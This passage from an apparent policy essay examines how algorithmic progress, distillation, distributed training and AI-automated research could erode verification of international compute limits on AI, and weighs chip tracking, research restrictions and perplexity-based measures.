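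The estimates are so far apart because developers often keep their training compute secret, and because benchmarks quickly become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years. Epoch AI also points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times more efficient, which is hard to believe when the two designs look fairly similar. Better training data probably explains much of the gain. Another technique, distillation, uses a strong model to train a weaker one with less compute. An early example kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the compute. A cheat with access to somebody else's strong model could therefore need far less compute than the first developer did.

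*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is more encouraging for inspectors. It found that most of the measured progress came from a few changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If later improvements follow the same pattern, a small hidden project will gain less from them than the leading companies will, and a limit on the size of training runs will itself slow progress.

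I would not rely heavily on this for treaty design, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of the threshold in the opening example.

 The gains from better data and distillation may also not need large runs.

### Running a model for longer

Limits on training rest on the assumption that training produces a model's capability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, weaken that assumption. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training. A verification regime that looked only for ever larger training runs would have missed GPT-5, the better model.

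A model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study for MIRI of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones, so Barnett would much rather prevent the training.

A hidden site with a few chips can still run only a few copies of a model, so a state that wanted a million AI researchers would need a large data centre. But this limit is weakening too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the computation needed to run a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a hidden site of fixed size could do nine times as much work after two years.

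### Training across many sites

Inspectors look for large buildings, so a developer who could train one model across many small ones would be much harder to catch. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two versions of this that people often confuse: distributed training, in which one developer links several of its own clusters, and decentralised training, in which many independent contributors lend their computers.

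Large developers have a legitimate reason to link clusters, because a single site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Each would use more than 800 megawatts, so satellites could easily find them. Smaller sites are a harder problem. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, which would all fall below the current floor. They warn that even modest technical progress could force a regime to adopt very invasive monitoring.

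According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the largest published training run using these low-communication methods produced Covenant-72B with 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is about half the level at which the MIRI draft's ban begins, and about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that decentralised training is growing about twentyfold a year. At that rate, decentralised runs would grow from Covenant-72B's size to 10²⁶ operations in less than two years. Epoch AI still thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. This makes volunteers less of a concern, but a state could use chips it already owns.

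Rahman concludes that spreading a run across more sites could get around existing and proposed compute limits, though it would cost more. Besides chip tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence work, Rahman recommends requiring owners to register clusters with a lot of memory as well as those with a lot of computing power. Chip tracking is especially useful because spreading out a run wastes computation, so a cheater needs more chips. Using more sites also increases the number of people who might reveal the run.

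Some sceptics think compute monitoring will fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Mueller's argument that AI is just distributed computing, so controlling it would require controlling all distributed computing. That goes too far while so few factories make the best chips, but the argument would become much more convincing if ordinary computers could do the same work.

### AI that speeds up research

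All these trends would move faster if AI did more of the research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. There are signs of the same change at OpenAI. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

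If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic research, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the margin in the central example would shrink from 2.1 years to about one. Research may not speed up that smoothly. Experiments need chips, and Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. But inspectors would be unwise to count on such a bottleneck, since nobody has measured how much it would slow research.

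### Restricting the research

The direct way to preserve the margin is to slow *g*, which the MIRI draft aims to do by banning some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors could check such a ban but leaves open exactly what it should cover.

Research leaves far fewer traces than a data centre, partly because researchers can carry ideas in their heads. Scher cites a finding by Barnett that developers could have produced about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. That hardware would draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as a few electric ovens, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

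Two things help inspectors detect a secret AI programme. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to test its results. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough that a government could notice if many of the best ones disappeared into a secret programme.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, which fall into four groups.

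| Target | Examples |
|---|---|
| Secret projects | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Known AI organisations | AI that reviews their code, resident auditors, approval of research plans in advance |
| Declared chips | Checks for unfamiliar training methods, monitoring of what models are working on |
| Spread of knowledge and models | Better security for algorithms, limits on AI that can do AI research |

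The check for unfamiliar training methods is clever because it would force a secret group to stay small or risk exposure. The group could invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but if it used the algorithm in a large declared data centre, inspectors could ask where it came from.

A ban would also deter people who obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce *g* from 3 to about 1.12 and extend the 2.1-year margin to 21 years. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could pursue the most promising ideas. After corresponding with the researchers who wrote the MIRI draft, Rahman assumed that efficiency would still improve by 50% a year, which gives a margin of 5.7 years.

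These restrictions would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and Scher warns that governments could use them to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Automation could also make them obsolete, because interviews and whistleblowers are useful while research needs people, and a secret site where AI systems did the research would need very few. However, inspectors could monitor those AI systems around the clock, which human researchers would object to.

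### Lower limits and fewer chips

An agreement can also adjust its limits as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues allow for this in the MIRI draft. The limit has to stay safe until the next revision takes effect, so

limit ≤ dangerous level ÷ *g*ᵀ,

where *T* is the number of years between revisions, including the time spent negotiating. If *g* is 3 and revisions take a year, the limit should be no more than a third of the dangerous level. If *g* is 10 and they take two years, it should be a hundredth.

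Daley therefore wants short cycles of testing and revision. But either government could delay a revision that hurt its own companies. The agreement could avoid this by lowering the limit automatically each year unless both governments agreed to leave it alone. The limit would still eventually reach the detection floor, and lowering it further wouldn't help because inspectors couldn't enforce it.

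Limits on the total number of chips would hold up better. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that chip tracking still works as the dangerous amount of compute falls, because inspectors follow each chip individually. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) adds that slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic research too. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete.

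Even a perfect cap on new chips would not remove those already hidden. Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100-equivalents before an agreement begins and a tenth of them fail each year. After two years it has 81,000 left, but with *g* at 3 they can achieve what 729,000 could at the start. A cap on chips therefore works best together with some restraint on research.

AI may also improve detection by comparing satellite images, shipping records and power data faster than human analysts can. If the detection floor halved every year while *g* was 3, the margin would last 5.7 years instead of 2.1. If the floor fell by a factor of three every year, the margin would never run out. No published evidence shows detection improving at near that rate, and Daley points out that AI also helps with evasion.

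### What to measure

Since compute is becoming a poorer guide to capability, some developers want to measure the models themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies compare models by how well they predict text. The measure is

loss = −average of ln(*p*), and perplexity = e^loss,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that prediction was as hard, on average, as guessing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although they help its competitors see where it stands.

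A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity has a large advantage over compute as a measure of capability because it usually reflects the improvement when a better algorithm lets a company train a stronger model with the same chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from METR that perplexity is much better than compute alone for this reason.

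In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but disagreed with basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan argued that a limit based on it would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

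Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best open models overall. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

For rival states the bigger problem is access. Inspectors can look for chips before a training run begins, but they can measure perplexity only on a model they are shown. A state could hand over a weaker model, so inspectors would need to confirm that the declared chips had trained the model they were given. Perplexity would be more useful for setting next year's compute limit than for replacing it. Setting the limit would still require judgement. Baker and colleagues caution that proving a model stayed below some number doesn't show that the number was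 the right one.

### Time to prepare

An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Daley takes this as evidence that shared technical work can come before political agreement, but says the work on AI can't take that long.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Even if that is five years too early, there would be only a quarter or a third as much time to develop verification as there was for the test ban. Engineers might need two years just to design and test secure monitoring devices. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold if *g* is 3, and a hundredfold if it is 10. By the time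 devices designed for today's large data centres were ready, much smaller data centres could be dangerous.

It makes sense for governments to start with whatever would be hardest to undo later. Barnett classes algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. Governments could start recording who owns chips, steer small buyers towards renting computing power from large data centres, and require new chips to report their location. These steps don't need a treaty, and they would make a later one easier to verify. Barnett also warns that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so governments that wait for a clear signal could act too late.

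### Whether a single authority would keep up

A single authority would have a real advantage in speed. If two rivals needed two years to agree on a lower limit and an authority needed three months, with *g* at 3 the rivals would have to set their limit at a ninth of the dangerous level, while the authority could set it at about three-quarters. An authority could also inspect thousands of small sites without asking each government to agree.

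A global authority would have no better sensors, though. In the central example, a dangerous month-long run takes 100,000 chips at first. That number falls to 16, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave undeclared, in eight years if *g* is 3 and in less than four if *g* is 10. Any inspectorate would then have to search ordinary offices and homes. A global authority might have the power to do that, but it would need surveillance on a scale that many people would consider worse than the risk.

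The consultants of 1946 wanted the authority to do its own research so that it could recognise new dangers early. In AI, that research would also produce more efficient methods that make hidden projects easier, and a single leak could spread those methods everywhere. The authority could avoid this by not doing frontier research, but it would then be less likely to recognise someone else's breakthrough.
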